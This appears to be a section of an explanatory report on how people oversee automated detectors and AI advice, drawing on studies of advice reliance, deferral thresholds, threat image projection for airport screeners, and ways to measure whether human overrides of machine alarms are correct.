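A warning takes almost no effort to add, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested one on 131 people in four experiments at Paderborn University and online. Participants sorted images alone, then again in a later session with advice from a pretend AI. Some sorted coloured shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

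The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but could make mistakes. They also told one group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gain in d′ with advice | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was right | about +1.5 | about +1.4 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |
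| Switched to right advice that contradicted their earlier answer | 74% | 74% |
| Switched to wrong advice that contradicted their earlier answer | 35% | 34% |

The sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. (The switching rates include some changes of mind that would have happened without advice, because the two answers came from different days.)

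This was a fairly weak test, since both groups knew the AI could be wrong and the warning came only before the task. Peters and Scharlau mention another experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance. Still, an employer shouldn't count a warning as a safeguard without testing it.

### Practising on the machine's real mistakes

People can reject bad advice selectively if they know where the machine tends to fail. For example, a screener who knew only the overall false-alarm rate of the simulated airport detector could be misled by its alarms on electronic devices, because it flagged most of the harmless ones. Practice with real examples could correct that.

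Experiencing the machine's errors doesn't seem to be enough to make people better at using its advice. Peters and Scharlau's participants noticed when the AI's advice got worse. They reported less trust in it during the run of bad advice, and their trust didn't recover. Yet once the advice improved, they performed just as they had before the bad run, with a d′ of about 2.0. The paper mentions feedback only for the practice images, so participants may never have learned which advice was wrong.

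Feedback seems a promising remedy, and Berger and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies supports this, but there is little direct evidence from threat reviewers. Trainers would have to collect both the machine's misses and its false alarms, and update the examples whenever the software changed. They should also tell trainees how common these errors are in actual use, because a practice set full of the machine's mistakes could teach people to distrust a good machine.

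### Which cases should go to a person?

Another option is to let the machine settle the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to people. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier baggage system that works this way. Researchers call handing a case to a person "deferral". The basic rule is to defer when the expected loss from the person's decision, including their time, is lower than the expected loss from the machine's best choice.

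Let *q* be the chance that a case is a threat, given the machine's evidence. A miss costs *M*, a false alarm costs *A*, and a person's time costs *T*. If the person's hit and false-alarm rates on such cases are *H* and *F*, the machine should defer when:

$$q(1-H)M + (1-q)FA + T < \min\big(qM,\ (1-q)A\big)$$

The left side is the cost of asking the person. On the right, *qM* is the expected cost of clearing the case and (1 − *q*)*A* is the expected cost of flagging it.

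Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and having a person check a case is a tenth as bad as a false alarm. If the person catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 20% of harmless cases, the machine should clear cases with less than about a 0.4% chance of being a threat, flag those above 3.4% and send the ones in between to the person. A bag with a 50% chance of containing a bomb should therefore go straight to a search, even though the machine's prediction is very uncertain.

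The person's hit and false alarm rates have to come from the cases they would receive, which are often hard. If those rates were 60% and 30%, only cases between about 0.7% and 1.5% would be worth deferring to the person. If the person were guessing, no cases would be worth deferring.

Deferral saves labour, but it fails when the machine is confidently wrong. If a smuggler finds a disguise that makes the software report almost no chance of a threat, no person will see the bag. Sending people a random sample of the confidently cleared cases would give them some chance of discovering the problem.

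### Planting threats in real bags

Airports already test screeners by projecting stored images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags, a method called threat image projection (TIP). If the screener raises an alarm, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the projected image. The system also displays a message when the screener misses a projected threat.

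*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport where the system planted threats in 2.9% of images. If one bag in 10,000 held a real threat, planting would make threats seem nearly 300 times as common. This should make screeners more willing to raise an alarm, so they may catch more threats but also stop more harmless bags. Planted threats also give screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide, and EU airports use screeners' hit rates on them to decide who needs more training.

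The images don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

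Screeners might learn to spot flaws in the projected images instead of the weapons, so Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but removing that clue would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to about 12.8%. Simple bags distorted the results much more. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, and excluding the simple ones lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

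A screener's score also depends on luck, because some planted threats are harder to detect than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) estimated it in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* by correlating different parts of each screener's record. The correlation never exceeded 0.58 for cabin baggage, where nearly everyone scored very highly, but was above 0.9 for hold baggage after six months.

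With 1.2 million planted images from 728 screeners, Buser and colleagues could calculate how many images a fair score requires. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Raising the reliability of a screener's score from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many images. In the first half-year, a screener needed 93 images to reach 0.7 and 357 to reach 0.9. By the eighth half-year, average scores had risen and screeners differed less, so reaching 0.9 required 728 images, more than any screener had seen. An airport that disciplines screeners based on a few dozen images is acting on scores that partly reflect chance.

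Scores on planted threats are related to real detection. In 1,184 covert tests, where people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners scored higher on planted threats than in the covert tests, so planted-threat scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real bombs would get through.

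However, TIP as most airports use it for cabin baggage can't measure how well people oversee a machine. The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automatic explosives detection, so the scores measure people working alone. The system also recorded no usable false-alarm rate. Hofer and Schwaninger found that cabin screeners' alarm rates on bags without planted threats ranged from 0% to 19%, so a screener could score well simply by stopping many more bags than others did. Hold-baggage systems avoid this problem by also showing stored images of harmless bags.

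To test oversight, an airport would need to plant threats that the detector flags, threats it misses and harmless items it wrongly flags. This may be harder with newer CT scanners because their images are three-dimensional. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, by Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, describes inserting a believable object into such an image as a significant challenge.

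### A test of the person and machine together

The same approach could work for face matches, school cameras or target nominations, as long as the testers know the right answers and nobody acts on a planted case.

| What to test or record | How to do it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, machine alone, and both | Use equally difficult cases for all three | Whether the person improves on the machine |
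| Realistic base rates | Keep threats rare, and report hits and false alarms separately | Whether people still notice threats after long runs of harmless cases |
| The machine's errors in both directions | Include false alarms, silent misses and alarms on the wrong object | Whether people catch errors or copy them |
| The final outcome | Follow each case through to the search, arrest or strike | Whether a correct rejection actually stops the response |
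| Decision time | Give people the same workload and deadline as on the job | Whether they can check properly in the time they have |
| Agreed cases | Check a random sample against the truth | Errors that person and machine share |

Knowing how the machine performs alone can change how we interpret the results of people using it. Peters and Scharlau don't compare their participants with the pretend AI, but its accuracy allows a rough calculation if we assume its errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms. Advice that is right 90% of the time would have a d′ of about 2.6, but people using it achieved only 2.0. During the bad run, the advice averaged 60% accuracy, a d′ of about 0.5, and people achieved 1.3 to 1.4. People did worse than the good advice alone would have, but much better than the bad advice alone. Testing only one of these accuracy levels would have given a misleading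 answer about whether to keep the person.

Testing at realistic base rates requires a very large number of bags. Measuring a hit rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 threats, which means about 8,600 bags if 2.9% contain a planted threat, but 2.5 million if one in 10,000 does. Testers can instead plant more threats than would really occur, then use the measured hit and false-alarm rates to calculate how many alarms would be true in practice. They should also run some sessions with very few threats, to see whether people's hit and false-alarm rates change.

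The cases on which person and machine agree are easy to forget. Huang and colleagues took 33,819 baggage images from an airport, along with the decisions screeners had made at the checkpoint, and ran detection software on the same images. An expert then reviewed both sets of decisions. Most of the contraband was power banks, so the base rate was far higher than it would be for bombs.

| | Contraband | Harmless |
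|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 7,448 | 479 |
| Only the software flagged it | 840 | 4,473 |
| Only the screener flagged it | 339 | 745 |
| Neither flagged it | none listed | 19,495 |

The paper reports that stopping every bag flagged by either the screener or the software would catch 100% of the contraband. But its categories leave out contraband that both missed, so the figure would be 100% however many such items there were. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 38, since screeners missed about a tenth of the contraband the software found and would probably have missed a similar share of what it didn't find. If some items were hard for both to detect, we would expect more.

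A thorough check of 1,000 of the 19,495 bags on which the person and the machine agreed would find about two of those 38 items on average, but bombs are much too rare to find this way. If the check found no such items, there could still be nearly 60 in the whole group, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Two teams that override 5% of alarms

Organisations can easily record how many alarms people reject. Two teams might each review 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are real, and each reject 50 of the 1,000, or 5%.

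| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms correctly dismissed | 49 | 10 |
| Real threats wrongly dismissed | 1 | 40 |
| Real threats still flagged | 99 | 60 |
| False alarms still flagged | 851 | 890 |

Team A removes errors but also dismisses one real threat, while Team B dismisses 40% of the real threats the machine found. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the two teams were doing equally well.

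The share of overrides that were right separates these two teams (98% and 20%), but a team that dismissed 50 alarms at random would be right 90% of the time, because 90% of the alarms were false. Comparing the share of false alarms people dismiss with the share of real threats they dismiss is more informative. For the random team, both are 5%. Team A dismisses 5.4% of false alarms and 1% of threats, while Team B dismisses 1.1% of false alarms and 40% of threats.

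In Huang and colleagues' data, screeners cleared 5,313 of the 13,240 bags that the software flagged. If they had been reviewing its alarms, that would be an override rate of 40%. They were correct for 84% of those bags. They cleared 90% of the software's false alarms but also 10% of the contraband it found, or 840 items. The paper's totals for this kind of alarm review still count those items as caught. Counting them as missed lowers the hit rate from 96% to 86%, below the 90% that the screeners achieved alone. False alarms would fall from about 20% of harmless bags with the software alone to 2%, which might justify the additional misses if the contraband is power banks, but not if it is bombs.

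None of these figures covers threats the machine missed, so testers also need people's hit and false-alarm rates when it is silent. Douer and Meyer describe how to use both sets of rates to measure the weight people give the machine. Testers calculate the person's threshold after an alarm and after silence, then compare the gap with the ideal one. If the machine and person judge independently, the ideal gap is:

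$$\text{gap} = \frac{\ln LR(\text{alarm}) - \ln LR(\text{silence})}{d'_{\text{person}}}$$

For a machine with 90% hits and 10% false alarms and a person with a d′ of 1.68, the ideal gap is about 2.6 standard deviations of the person's evidence. A person who ignores the machine has a gap of zero, and one with a gap of 4 follows it too closely. The ideal gap doesn't depend on the base rate or on the costs of the two errors, so testers can compare teams that face different numbers of threats.
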